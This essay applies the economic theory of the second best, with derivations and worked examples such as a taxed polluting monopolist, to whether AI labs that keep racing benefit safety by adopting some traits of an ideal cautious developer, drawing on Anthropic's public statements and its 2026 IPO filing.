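# The theory of the second best and AI labs that copy part of an ideal safety lab

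## The question and what it assumes

The theory of the second best is a result in welfare economics about what to do when part of an ideal is out of reach. It bears on AI companies that say they cannot leave the competition to build the most capable systems but still adopt some habits of a more cautious developer. Anthropic, one such company, trained the first version of its language model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It kept working to make its models more capable, and according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It is hard to say whether holding Claude back for those months made anyone safer, because the delay may have put off a commercial rush or may just have let another company start it.

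The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition of an optimum cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best option and can even make things worse. Most people would first guess instead that if an ideal requires ten things and one is missing, having the other nine is the next best option.

Doing part of what an ideal requires doesn't always bring part of its benefit. Suppose a doctor prescribes a diuretic, which drains potassium from the body, and a potassium supplement to replace what is lost. If the pharmacy runs out of the diuretic, the patient no longer needs the supplement, and taking it alone may raise their potassium too high. If the doctor had prescribed a skin cream instead of the supplement, the shortage would be no reason to stop using it. The value of meeting only some conditions therefore depends heavily on whether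 they are useful without the others.

In economics, the first best is the outcome in which every requirement for an optimum, called an optimality condition, is met. The second best is the best outcome still available when one of those conditions can't be met. A racing lab is an AI company that will not, or believes it cannot, move more slowly than its rivals for long. The question is whether such a lab makes the world safer by adopting some traits of a perfectly cautious developer while lacking others. Partial imitation might instead do harm, as potassium supplements can when taken without the diuretic they were prescribed to offset.

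### The ideal safety lab

The first best needs a description before anyone can ask about departures from it. The ideal safety lab is an imagined developer that meets these conditions:

- It makes its models more capable only as fast as its ability to make them safe allows.
- It secures its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to run a copy) against theft and tampering.
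- It shares findings that help others build safely and withholds findings whose spread would add to the danger.
- Its commitments bind it, so that it cannot drop them when they become expensive.
- Outsiders with real access check its models and its conduct.
- It does as much safety research as the risk calls for, whatever the commercial budget would have left over.

No company meets this description, but real companies' stated aims include weaker versions of most of the items. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* groups the company's preparations under security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure that models do not cause harm on their own) and policy. The 2023 essay said that Anthropic planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate the models. It also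 said that Anthropic generally does not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since proposed principles for legislation that cover much of the same ground. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and a limit on the pace of the whole frontier.

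The condition about pace is harder to pin down than the others, because nobody knows how fast a lab can safely move. In *Core views*, Anthropic described a range of scenarios. In the most optimistic, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and an ideal lab could move quickly. In the most pessimistic, controlling a system much more capable than its makers is impossible, and Anthropic wrote that in this case "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". An ideal safety lab would then not advance the frontier at all. Two people can therefore agree on every condition in the list and still disagree about how close a given lab is to the ideal.

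Anthropic compares itself with an ideal lab. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its model to think and behave, it admits that it is not creating Claude "the way an idealized actor would in an idealized world". It says a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution, less commercial pressure, and more attention to the moral status of AI systems. Critics also compare labs with an ideal, usually one condition at a time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, attacks a delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 because nobody outside the company can audit the dates. This complaint about missing outside checks would stand even if the delay itself were a good idea.

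The benchmark is like perfect competition in economics, an ideal that people reason from without expecting to find it in practice. As the phrase about an idealised actor in an idealised world suggests, it partly describes the world around the lab, so some of its conditions are beyond one company's control. A lab can secure its weights by itself, at some expense. It has a much harder time binding itself when no court or regulator can enforce the promise, and even if it slows to a safe pace, it cannot make the rest of the industry do so.

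### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic's defense of its position starts from the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless. If so, the company argues in the constitution, it is better for safety-focused developers to be among those building the most capable models than to leave that work to others. It calls this a "calculated bet". The 2023 essay gives the scientific reasons: the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from studying them. Commercial success pays for this research and, according to Anthropic, gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy good practice, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He says the overall aim is to make the total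 risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, and he concedes that a company in the lead also accelerates the field.

In *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak finds the case unpersuasive mainly because the essay doesn't discuss the strong incentives to go faster that founders, funders and employees will all face. If the company expects to resist those incentives, it owes readers an argument for why it will succeed. The objection concerns whether a company that joins the race because safety research needs large models will keep racing for that reason, not whether the research needs them.

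### What "must race" means

The bet makes sense only if the race is a constraint the lab can't change. People who say a lab must race mean at least three different things, and they often switch between them within a paragraph.

Some mean that rivals will not stop. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. He does want frontier development to slow down, through law and agreements between governments and companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the registration document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but the other measures have to be industry-wide.

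If rivals will not stop, a world in which everyone moves at a safe pace is ruled out, but the lab is still free to slow down if it thinks that worthwhile. Going from "they will not stop" to "we cannot stop" requires another premise, that stopping alone would do no good or would do harm. That may well be true, but it needs its own argument. Amodei's "infeasible" describes a constraint, while his "undesirable" is a judgement about the best outcome. Someone who holds that judgement would decline to pause even if every rival agreed to.

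The constraint can also be money. A lab that falls behind loses customers, then investors, then the computing power it needs for research, including safety research. Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic's IPO filing that the company expects its business to lose to rivals unless it achieves what it calls "closing the loop", which he interprets as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. Tech Trenches quotes the filing's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*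 describes continuing pressure on the company to keep its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations.

The financial case that Anthropic "must race" looks weak over a few months and much stronger over several years. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so it could probably survive a slow quarter or two. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash, which is hard to reconcile with a long pause. Anthropic is partly responsible for this pressure, since it signed the commitments.

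The remaining and least flattering reading is that the lab chooses to race and calls its choice a necessity. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post of October 2025, distinguishes people who sincerely try to make advanced AI go well inside a race they cannot stop from people who are drawn in by status and then persuade themselves that they have to build it first because they will do it most safely. A commenter lists other motives that would produce the same belief, including a desire for wealth, importance or some control over large events. The same commenter accuses Amodei of having done much to cause the race that Anthropic cites in its own defence, though a forum comment is weak evidence for that charge. The commenter's more useful point is that sincere argument and bias can both influence the same person, in almost any proportion.

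Conduct is better evidence than professed motives, though it is not conclusive. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If this is right, it counts equally against the idea that the company only wants to be first and the idea that it had no room to slow down.

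It matters whether a lab is forced to race or chooses to, because Lipsey and Lancaster took the obstacle as given. In their problem, something outside the decision-maker's control blocks one condition, and the decision-maker does as well as possible around it. A lab making a second-best excuse likewise argues that since it has to race, no one should fault it for lacking the ideal lab's other traits, because those traits might do no good, or even do harm, in a developer that is racing. If the lab does not have to race, the first premise of that argument is false. Suppose the pharmacy has plenty of the diuretic but the patient dislikes taking it. The doctor can soundly advise a patient who will not budge to leave out the potassium too, but that advice does not justify the refusal, and the doctor's first recommendation is still to take both.

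The conditional advice is still useful to other people. A regulator with narrow powers, or an employee with no say over strategy, may have to treat the lab's decision to race as fixed, whatever its motive, and can still ask which cautious habits are worth demanding from such a lab. It is also hard to separate being forced to race from choosing to. If a leading company accelerates the field, as Amodei grants, then it caused some of the pressure that its rivals put on it.

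### What counts as worse

From here on, copying a trait makes things worse if it raises the chance of catastrophe while the lab's other conduct stays the same. Catastrophe means harm on the scale of the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic describes in its filing, as quoted by CBS News. Lost profits and delayed medical discoveries do not count, though Amodei gives the benefits of AI as one reason against a pause, and a fuller accounting would have to include them.

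The question compares a lab that has the trait with the same lab without it. In both cases the lab races, with the same security and the same policy on safety research, and its conduct differs only in that one trait. The comparison counts the trait's effects, including rivals' reactions and any revenue the lab loses by holding a model back, but not separate decisions such as hiring more safety researchers. Labs and their critics usually make broader comparisons. Amodei compares a world with Anthropic to a world without it, and a critic may compare Anthropic with the ideal safety lab or with a company that quits the race.

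Under this definition, three complaints about partial imitation are easy to confuse. The first is that copying the trait is not optimal, because the lab could have lowered the risk further by doing something else. The second is that copying it hardly changes the chance of catastrophe. The third and most serious is that copying it does harm, which is what "worse" means. Lipsey and Lancaster's result gives a general reason to doubt that copying a trait is optimal, and it shows that copying can do harm. Whether a particular trait has done harm depends on the facts of the case.

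Critics could make any of the three claims about Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold Claude back. The decision was not optimal if, say, an early release to a few outside researchers would have taught the field more at little risk. It achieved little if rivals were going to close the gap within the year whatever Anthropic did. It did harm if an early public release would have made catastrophe less likely, perhaps because a company that tested its models more carefully would then have been the first to reach a mass audience, and its habits would have set the standard for those that followed.

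## The second-best theorem, its derivation and a worked example

Until the 1950s, economists who advised on policy mostly believed that each condition of an optimum was worth meeting by itself. If price ought to equal marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) in every industry, they saw progress whenever one more industry met that condition, even if others did not. Peter Bohm, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), calls this the conventional wisdom of the time and writes that Lipsey and Lancaster's article seems to have come as a shock.

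### Where the result came from

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) collected several of the exceptions to the conventional wisdom that had already been published in trade and tax theory. One concerned customs unions, whose members abolish tariffs among themselves but keep them against other countries. In 1950 Jacob Viner showed that a customs union could make world production less efficient, although free traders had tended to assume that any cut in tariffs would make it more efficient.

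Suppose a country can buy cloth from a distant producer for 10 or from a neighbour for 12, and charges a tariff of 3 on both. Its merchants buy from the distant producer, paying 13 instead of 15. If the country then forms a customs union with its neighbour, it removes the tariff on the neighbour's cloth. That cloth now costs merchants 12, while the distant producer's still costs 13, so they switch. Abolishing one of the two tariffs has therefore raised the cost of producing the country's cloth from 10 to 12.

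Andrew Ozga found in 1955 that a country that adopted free trade while others kept their tariffs could lower its own real income and the world's. Tax theorists had a similar difficulty, because no government can tax leisure directly. An income tax makes leisure cheaper relative to everything people buy, while a tax on a single good distorts its price relative to other goods. Ian Little argued in 1951 that nobody could say in advance which was worse. W. J. Corlett and D. C. Hague then showed that a set of unequal taxes could be better than both, with the highest rates on goods that people use together with leisure.

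The general worry predates these cases, and Hammond (2000), in *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem*, traces it to Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls that he noticed the common pattern while reading Ozga's article at the London School of Economics. He mentioned it to Lancaster, who had had a similar thought while reading Samuelson and who wrote a general proof that afternoon. Harry Johnson, an editor of the *Review of Economic Studies*, persuaded them to combine the proof with Lipsey's work on customs unions and a survey of the literature. The participants later disagreed about the credit, and Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, quotes a letter in which Johnson claimed that the idea was really his. Gradoz also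 notes that the first printing had many errors, and that Lipsey and Lancaster both used a corrected version when they republished the article.

Lipsey and Lancaster wrote that once one condition cannot be met, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The Paretian conditions are the requirements for an outcome in which no change could benefit one person without harming another.

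### The derivation

The proof does not depend on markets. In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, Wiens (2019) separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and argues that the theorem applies wherever people weigh several criteria that trade off against each other.

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be quantities that someone can choose, such as the amounts of n goods an economy produces. The function F(x₁, …, xₙ) gives the value of each combination, such as the total welfare it brings. The equation Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes which combinations are feasible. Labour and materials are limited, so producing more of one good means producing less of another. The problem is to make F as large as possible while keeping Φ = 0. Both functions are smooth, so a small change in any quantity changes their values only slightly.

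The standard method puts a price on the constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, and looks for the point at which no small change in any quantity would increase F − λΦ. Write Fᵢ for the rate at which F rises when xᵢ alone increases a little, and Φᵢ for the rate at which xᵢ uses up what is available. At the best point, every quantity satisfies

Fᵢ − λΦᵢ = 0.

The multiplier λ is the same in all n equations, so dividing the equation for good i by the equation for good n removes it:

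Fᵢ / Fₙ = Φᵢ / Φₙ, for i = 1, …, n − 1.

These are the first-best conditions. The left side is how much of good n people would accept in exchange for one unit of good i, and the right side is how much of good n the economy must give up to make that unit. If a coat is worth three loaves to people and the economy must give up two loaves to make it, the economy should make more coats until the two rates are equal. When every price equals marginal cost, competitive markets make the rates equal for every pair of goods at once.

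Now suppose that something keeps the ratio for good 1 away from its proper value:

F₁ / Fₙ = k · Φ₁ / Φₙ, where k is not 1.

If a monopolist sells good 1 at twice its marginal cost while good n sells at its marginal cost, then k = 2. Real monopolists don't charge a constant multiple of marginal cost, because their most profitable price changes with demand. Lipsey says he and Lancaster meant k only as an illustration.

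The obstacle is a second constraint, and it needs a multiplier of its own, μ. The price of the original constraint will usually change too, so it gets a new symbol, β. The expression to maximise becomes

F − βΦ − μ(F₁/Fₙ − kΦ₁/Φₙ),

and at its best point every quantity satisfies

Fᵢ − βΦᵢ − μHᵢ = 0.

The new term Hᵢ measures how a small increase in xᵢ disturbs the ratio that the obstacle controls. Written out, it is

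Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ² − k(ΦₙΦ₁ᵢ − Φ₁Φₙᵢ)/Φₙ².

The terms with two subscripts are cross-derivatives. F₁ᵢ is the rate at which the value of a little more of good 1 changes as people get more of good i, and Fₙᵢ is the corresponding rate for good n. Φ₁ᵢ and Φₙᵢ are the rates at which the costs of goods 1 and n change as the economy makes more of good i.

Dividing by the equation for good n, as before, gives the second-best conditions:

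Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Φᵢ/Φₙ) × (1 + μHᵢ/(βΦᵢ)) / (1 + μHₙ/(βΦₙ)).

This is the first-best condition multiplied by a correction factor. In the first-best problem, the best choice of good i depended only on whether its value justified what had to be given up for it. Now a change in good i also affects the ratio that the obstacle fixes, and the best choice has to account for that effect. The first-best condition still holds for good i only if the correction factor equals 1. Wiens reports that this is true only when F and Φ meet restrictive "separability" requirements (roughly, that the conditions do not interact).

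The factor can be above or below 1, depending partly on the cross-derivatives, and we usually can't tell their signs from theory alone. For example, more butter makes bread more valuable but margarine less valuable. Lipsey and Lancaster therefore concluded that nothing general can be said about the direction or size of the departures a second best requires. If a tax on one good can't be removed, the best response may be a higher tax on some goods, a lower tax on others and a subsidy on the rest.

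### The derivation with numbers

Suppose three quantities, x₁, x₂ and x₃, add up to 90, and let F = x₁x₂x₃. Wiens uses a product like this to score imaginary societies on equality, freedom and security. At the first best, each quantity is 30 and F is 27,000. Now suppose an obstacle forces x₃ to be twice x₁, so that k = 2.

Keeping the remaining first-best condition means setting x₂ equal to x₃, which gives quantities of 18, 36 and 36 and an F of 23,328. The best available choice is 20, 30 and 40, which gives an F of 24,000. At that point F₂/F₃ is 4/3, whereas the first-best condition requires it to be 1. The formula gives the same ratio. With β at 800, μ at −4,000, H₂ at zero and H₃ at 1/20, the correction factor is 1/(1 − 1/4), or 4/3.

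This person loses 2.8% of the best attainable value by following the old rule. The loss would be less than 0.1% with a smaller obstacle (k = 1.1) and almost 9% with a larger one (k = 5). A proof that a rule is not optimal therefore does not show whether breaking it is worth the trouble.

The example also doesn't show whether following the rule does harm, because that depends on the alternative. Someone who already has 20, 30 and 40 would lose by adopting the rule. Someone who has 25, 15 and 50, which also satisfies the constraint, has an F of only 18,750 and would gain a good deal.

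### A tariff that nobody can remove

Lipsey and Lancaster's own trade example shows how much the result can depend on the signs of the cross-derivatives. A small country makes one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z, at fixed world prices. It has a tariff on Z that it cannot change. Without that tariff, the best tariff on Y would be zero. The tariff on Z leads people to buy too little Z and too much X, and a tariff on Y can reduce or worsen this distortion.

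Lipsey's answer depends on how Y relates to the other two goods. If people consume Y together with the home good, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z, because discouraging Y also discourages the home good, which people buy too much of. If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff on it lies between zero and the tariff on Z. If people consume Y together with Z, the government should subsidise Y so that they buy more Z as well. A minister who knows only that the tariff on Z can't be changed therefore can't tell whether to tax Y more than Z, tax it less or subsidise it.

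### The polluting monopolist

Two corrections can each do harm when a government makes only one of them, but do good when it makes both. The standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. James Buchanan showed in 1969 that a corrective tax on such a firm can lower welfare. As a monopolist, the firm sells too little to keep its price up, and as a polluter it sells too much because it ignores the damage it does to others.

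Suppose that demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 50 of damage to other people, so its full cost to society is 70. Buyers value Q units at 100Q − Q²/2 in total. Subtracting the full cost of 70Q leaves welfare:

W = 30Q − Q²/2.

Welfare is highest at Q = 30, where the price is 70 and W is 450. Tax payments do not appear in the formula, because they only move money from the firm to the government.

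Without a tax, a monopolist produces 40 units rather than 30. To sell one more unit it has to lower its price on all of them, so an extra unit brings in 100 − 2Q instead of the full price. It expands until this equals its own cost of 20 per unit. Competing firms would expand until the price itself fell to 20, at Q = 80. A tax raises the firms' cost per unit, and the same two rules then give the other outputs in the table.

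| Market and tax | Output | Price | Value to buyers | Production cost | Pollution damage | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 40 | 60 | 3,200 | 800 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | 20 | 4,800 | 1,600 | 4,000 | −800 |
| Monopoly, tax of 50 | 15 | 85 | 1,387.5 | 300 | 750 | 337.5 |
| Competition, tax of 50 | 30 | 70 | 2,550 | 600 | 1,500 | 450 |
| Monopoly, tax of 20 | 30 | 70 | 2,550 | 600 | 1,500 | 450 |

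An ideal market would have competition and a tax equal to the damage. If a government starts with an untaxed monopoly, introducing only competition lowers welfare by 1,200, and introducing only the tax lowers it by 62.5. Introducing both raises welfare by 50.

The monopoly already reduces pollution, as the tax would, because it restricts output to keep its price up. Its price of 60 is not far below the full social cost of 70. If competition removes the markup, the price drops to 20 and pollution doubles. If the government instead adds the full tax to the markup, the price rises past the social cost to 85, and buyers go without units that were worth more to them than their full cost.

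The tax lowers welfare by 62.5 under monopoly and raises it by 1,250 under competition. Two conditions interact in this way when the value of meeting one depends on whether the other holds. Without this interaction, the government could judge the tax without considering market structure and would get the same answer in both markets.

A government that cannot end the monopoly can still raise welfare to the full 450 with a tax of 20. Welfare rises with the tax up to that point and then falls. At a tax of 40 it is back to 400, its level with no tax, and only a higher tax leaves people worse off than no tax. It is therefore better to charge the monopolist for part of the damage than for all of it.

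The government needs to know more to set this tax than to set the ideal one. In a competitive market, it can set the tax equal to the damage. To arrive at 20, it also has to know the demand curve and the firm's costs. Lipsey writes that he and Lancaster believed second-best conditions would be far too complex to be realistic guides to policy, and an actual economy has far more unknowns than this market.

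### How the answer changes with the damage

These results depend on the size of the damage. The textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities* points out that a market without full competition may produce too much or too little pollution, whereas a competitive one always produces too much. With damage of d per unit, the best output in this market is 80 − d, while an untaxed monopolist makes 40 whatever the damage. The monopolist therefore produces too much if d is above 40, too little if d is below 40, and the right amount if d is 40.

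If the damage is only 10, ending the monopoly without a tax raises welfare from 2,000 to 2,400, since the high price was the bigger problem. If the damage is 60, a full tax on the monopolist raises welfare from zero to 150. The two corrections, each made alone, both do harm only when the damage is between 20 and about 53, a range that includes the figure of 50.

The best tax on the monopolist also changes sign. It equals 2d − 80, which is 20 when the damage is 50, zero when it is 40, and −20 when it is 30. In the last case the government should pay the polluter to produce more. An adviser who knew only that the firm was both a monopolist and a polluter could not say whether to tax or subsidise it.

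The example is simplified in two ways. First, it assumes a fixed amount of pollution per unit, so taxing the product is the same as taxing the smoke. If the firm could clean up its production, the two taxes would differ, and Plott argues in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* that a tax on the product is the wrong remedy except under rather restrictive conditions. Second, the example has only one good, so welfare depends on a single quantity and a well-chosen tax can achieve the full first best despite the monopoly, which is unusual. In the three-quantity example, even the best response to the obstacle left F at 24,000 instead of 27,000.

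### What the theorem proves and what it leaves open

The theorem implies that when a market fails one condition of the ideal, meeting another isn't guaranteed to improve it. An adviser therefore can't assume that adding a pollution tax to such a market would be an improvement just because an ideal market has one. The tax may still be an improvement, but the adviser has to show that from the facts of the case.

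It is easy to read too much into the theorem's wording. "No longer desirable" means only that meeting the remaining conditions is not optimal, not that it does harm. "In general" is used in the mathematical sense, meaning that the old conditions don't describe the new optimum except in special cases. It is not an estimate of how often meeting them makes things worse.

Lipsey and Lancaster went further, writing that a situation that meets more of the conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets fewer, and is not even likely to be. The polluting monopolist proves the first claim. The second is harder to support, because the derivation contains no probabilities and so can't show how often real economies resemble the monopolist with damage of 50 rather than the one with damage of 60. It makes most sense as a denial of any general presumption in favour of partial fulfilment. Yew-Kwang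 Ng later tried to supply such a presumption with what he called third-best theory, which Lipsey disputes in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012).

There is no general presumption against meeting only some of the conditions either. Suppose a monopolist already pays a full pollution tax, and someone proposes abolishing it on second-best grounds. Abolition raises welfare by 62.5 if damage is 50 per unit, but lowers it by 150 if damage is 60. Someone who wants to drop a condition needs the same evidence as someone who wants to impose it, and so does a racing lab that cites the theorem as a reason to give up a cautious habit.

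A second best can also resemble the ideal. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the result concerns the ratios at which quantities trade off, and that the quantities themselves can stay the same. In the three-quantity example, x₂ is 30 at both the first best and the second best, and only its relation to the other two quantities changes.

An obstacle has this effect only if it prevents one of the optimality conditions from holding, which a shortage of resources need not do. If the three quantities had to add up to 60 instead of 90, the ideal would be out of reach, but the best choice would still be to keep them equal, at 20 each. Wiens complains that political theorists often treat any barrier to an ideal as enough to trigger the theorem.

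An obstacle that upsets one first-best condition may leave another intact. Hammond notes that Lipsey and Lancaster established their claim under particular assumptions about the distortion. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees studied a different restriction, in which a government cannot pay fixed sums to individuals or collect fixed sums from them but can set a separate tax on each good. They found that under their assumptions the second best still requires efficient production, which is one of the conditions of the first best.

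The derivation has one obstacle, while real economies have many. Lipsey says the single obstacle stood for the large number that nobody can remove in given circumstances. A natural reply to the theorem is that policymakers should correct each distortion at its source. Suranovic, in *The Theory of the Second-Best*, attributes a version of this reply to Jagdish Bhagwati, who showed that the best policy usually targets the distortion directly and that tariffs are usually an inferior substitute. This is good advice when there are two faults and two remedies, as in the polluting monopoly. Lipsey objects that no government can remove every distortion at once, and a government that removes only some of them still faces a second-best problem.

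He gives the example of a developing country that follows standard advice and abolishes its "distorting" subsidy on sugar. Subsidised American producers then wipe out its sugar industry, and the former workers remain unemployed. But he rejects the charge that second-best theory can justify any intervention at all. He thinks competitive markets are the best known way of allocating resources, and that anyone who wants to depart from them should give a well-reasoned argument that doing so will help in the particular case.

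## When meeting some of an ideal's conditions still helps

Lipsey and Lancaster refuted the general argument for meeting whichever optimality conditions can be met. Economists have since looked for narrower arguments to replace it. Each depends on certain assumptions, and much of the disagreement is about how often they hold.

### Conditions that do not interact

Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued in 1965 that the theorem doesn't apply between parts of an economy that don't affect each other. As Lipsey describes their case, there must be no externalities (effects on people outside a sale, such as smoke), and the goods in question must be neither complements nor substitutes for the rest. These conditions are harder to meet than they sound. If the price of bread rises and people spend more on bread in total, they have less money for everything else, so the problem in the bread market affects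 other markets. To prevent this, people would have to spend the same total on bread whatever its price.

When quantities are separable, some first-best conditions can still hold despite an obstacle, as adding a fourth quantity to the three-quantity example shows. Suppose four quantities add up to 120, and F is their product. At the first best, each is 30. If an obstacle again forces x₃ to be twice x₁, the best choice is x₁ = 20, x₂ = 30, x₃ = 40 and x₄ = 30. The first-best condition that x₂ equals x₄ still holds, because the obstacle involves neither of them and their best ratio doesn't depend on x₁ or x₃. The condition that x₂ equals x₃ fails, as it did before. If x₂ could partly replace x₁, the shortage of x₁ would be a reason to have more x₂ than x₄, so the condition linking x₂ and x₄ would fail too.

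Few people think real economies are separable in this sense. Wiens cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's remark that separability would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products. Lipsey accepts the logic of the exception but says he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases. He and Lancaster had meant to exclude the exception by assuming a general equilibrium, in which everything depends on everything else.

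Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that a small policy change matters for welfare only in markets that it affects and that are already distorted. If few markets meet both conditions, an adviser can study those and ignore the rest. Lipsey replies that nearly every market is distorted in some way, and that nobody has shown that a typical policy affects only a few of them. His estimate that close to 100% of activities are distorted is only a first approximation, but he is right that an adviser who wants to ignore the rest of the economy needs evidence for doing so in each case.

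In *Piecemeal Policy in the Theory of Second Best* (1967), Davis and Whinston complained that most work on the subject assumed a benevolent policymaker who knew everything. A real official handles one sector at a time and wants to know when that is safe.

### Cutting the largest distortion first

If an official can't remove every distortion, starting with the worst seems sensible. In the 1970s, Tatsuo Hatta and Kunio Kawamata worked out conditions under which this improves welfare. The main condition is that the most heavily taxed good is a substitute for the others.

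Suppose a country puts no tax on its home good, a 20% tariff on one import, Z, and a 50% tariff on another, Y. People buy each good until one more unit is worth just what they pay for it. An extra dollar's worth of Y at world prices is therefore worth $1.50 to them, compared with $1.20 for Z and $1 for the home good. Cutting the tariff on Y leads people to buy more of it. If they give up some of the home good, they gain about 50 cents for each dollar they shift, and if they give up some Z, they gain about 30 cents.

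The rule can fail if people use Y together with the home good. Cheaper Y then leads them to buy more of the home good too, and less of Z. Each dollar that moves from Z to the home good loses 20 cents. Once the tariff on Y is just above 20%, moving a dollar from Z to Y gains almost nothing, but moving one from Z to the home good still loses 20 cents. Lipsey shows that in this case cutting the tariff on Y further must reduce welfare.

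Hatta proved a related result in 1986. Starting from any set of taxes, a government raises welfare by lowering the highest tax and raising the lowest, provided that its receipts rise in both markets and that both goods are substitutes for all other goods taken together. Lipsey adds that the proof assumes there are no other kinds of tax and no distortions, such as monopoly or pollution, that could invalidate the result.

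Two other rules need weaker assumptions about which goods replace which. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz's rule is that shrinking all distortions by the same proportion will generally raise welfare. Lipsey objects that nobody knows how to measure equal reductions in a tariff, a monopoly and a shortage of information. The other rule, from Jagdish Bhagwati and two colleagues, is that a small amount of a helpful policy is better than none. A small new tax on an undistorted good does almost no harm in that market, because the buyers it drives away valued the good at barely more than its cost, while its benefit in a distorted market elsewhere can be substantial. This works only if the newly taxed market had no distortion before the tax, and Lipsey finds it hard to think of a real market like that.

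He also disputes the common belief that two small distortions are better than one large one. He writes that a tariff of 50% on both imports can be worse than a tariff of 100% on one and none on the other. But by the formula he gives for this example, the two 50% tariffs lower the country's real income by 1.9%, while the single 100% tariff lowers it by 4.8%. The order reverses only when the two equal tariffs exceed roughly 800%. So the belief isn't always true, but in this example it holds at any tariff a government is likely to charge.

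### What to do under ignorance

All of these rules require some knowledge of how markets are connected. In *Towards a Theory of Third-Best* (1977), Ng argued that following the first-best rule is the best bet for a policymaker who lacks this knowledge.

Ng's argument has two premises. One is that each further step away from a policy's best level does more damage than the last, so a graph of welfare against the policy is concave. The other is that the policymaker doesn't know whether distortions elsewhere have raised or lowered that best level. Ng calls this "informational poverty".

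Suppose welfare is 100 − (t − m)², where t is a tax and m is the best level for it. In an undistorted economy m would be zero, but distortions elsewhere have moved it to either 5 or −5 with equal probability. A tax of zero gives welfare of 75 in either case. A tax of 2 gives 91 if m is 5 but only 51 if m is −5, for an average of 71. Any other departure from zero also lowers the average, because moving away from m reduces welfare by more than moving the same distance toward it would add.

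The argument is consistent with Lipsey and Lancaster. The first-best rule is not optimal in this example, since the best tax is either 5 or −5, but it is the best choice for someone who can't tell which. In *Effective altruism despite the second-best challenge* (2020), Ng extends the reasoning from governments to individuals who want to do good. He argues that they can raise expected welfare by focusing on areas with serious problems, and by allowing for indirect effects when they know enough about them.

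### Lipsey's reply

Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, answers that Ng's reasoning implies leaving existing policy alone. Real policymakers start with some existing tax, say 4, rather than an ideal economy with one new distortion. That tax isn't at the first-best level and probably isn't at the second-best level either. If they don't know whether the best tax is above or below 4, by Ng's logic they should keep it at 4.

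It matters what the ignorance is centred on, as the same welfare formula shows:

| Where the best tax may lie | Average welfare if the tax stays at 4 | Average welfare if it is cut to zero |
|---|---|---|
| At 5 or −5, centred on the first-best rule | 59 | 75 |
| At 9 or −1, centred on the current tax | 75 | 59 |

In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both their theories are formally correct. They dispute a premise that mathematics can't settle. Ng assumes that a policymaker who knows nothing should regard the best tax as equally likely to lie on either side of the first-best rule, while Lipsey assumes they should regard it as equally likely to lie on either side of the current policy. Lipsey thinks Ng's rule applies only where the first-best rule is already in force, while Ng thinks it applies either way.

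Which assumption is more reasonable depends on how the current policy came about. If someone set the tax at 4 after studying the local market, its level is evidence about where the best tax lies, and Lipsey's assumption makes sense. Ng's assumption looks better if the tax is left over from a forgotten budget dispute, because its level then gives very little evidence about the best tax.

Ng and Lipsey also disagree about what counts as ignorance. Ng gives the example of a factory that pays less tax than the known damage from its smoke, and he would raise the tax to equal the damage. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey says he would tax the smoke too, but that this isn't a case of informational poverty, because everyone knows which way to move. An adviser who knows that the polluter is also a monopolist is no longer ignorant even in Ng's sense, and shouldn't use Ng's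 rule.

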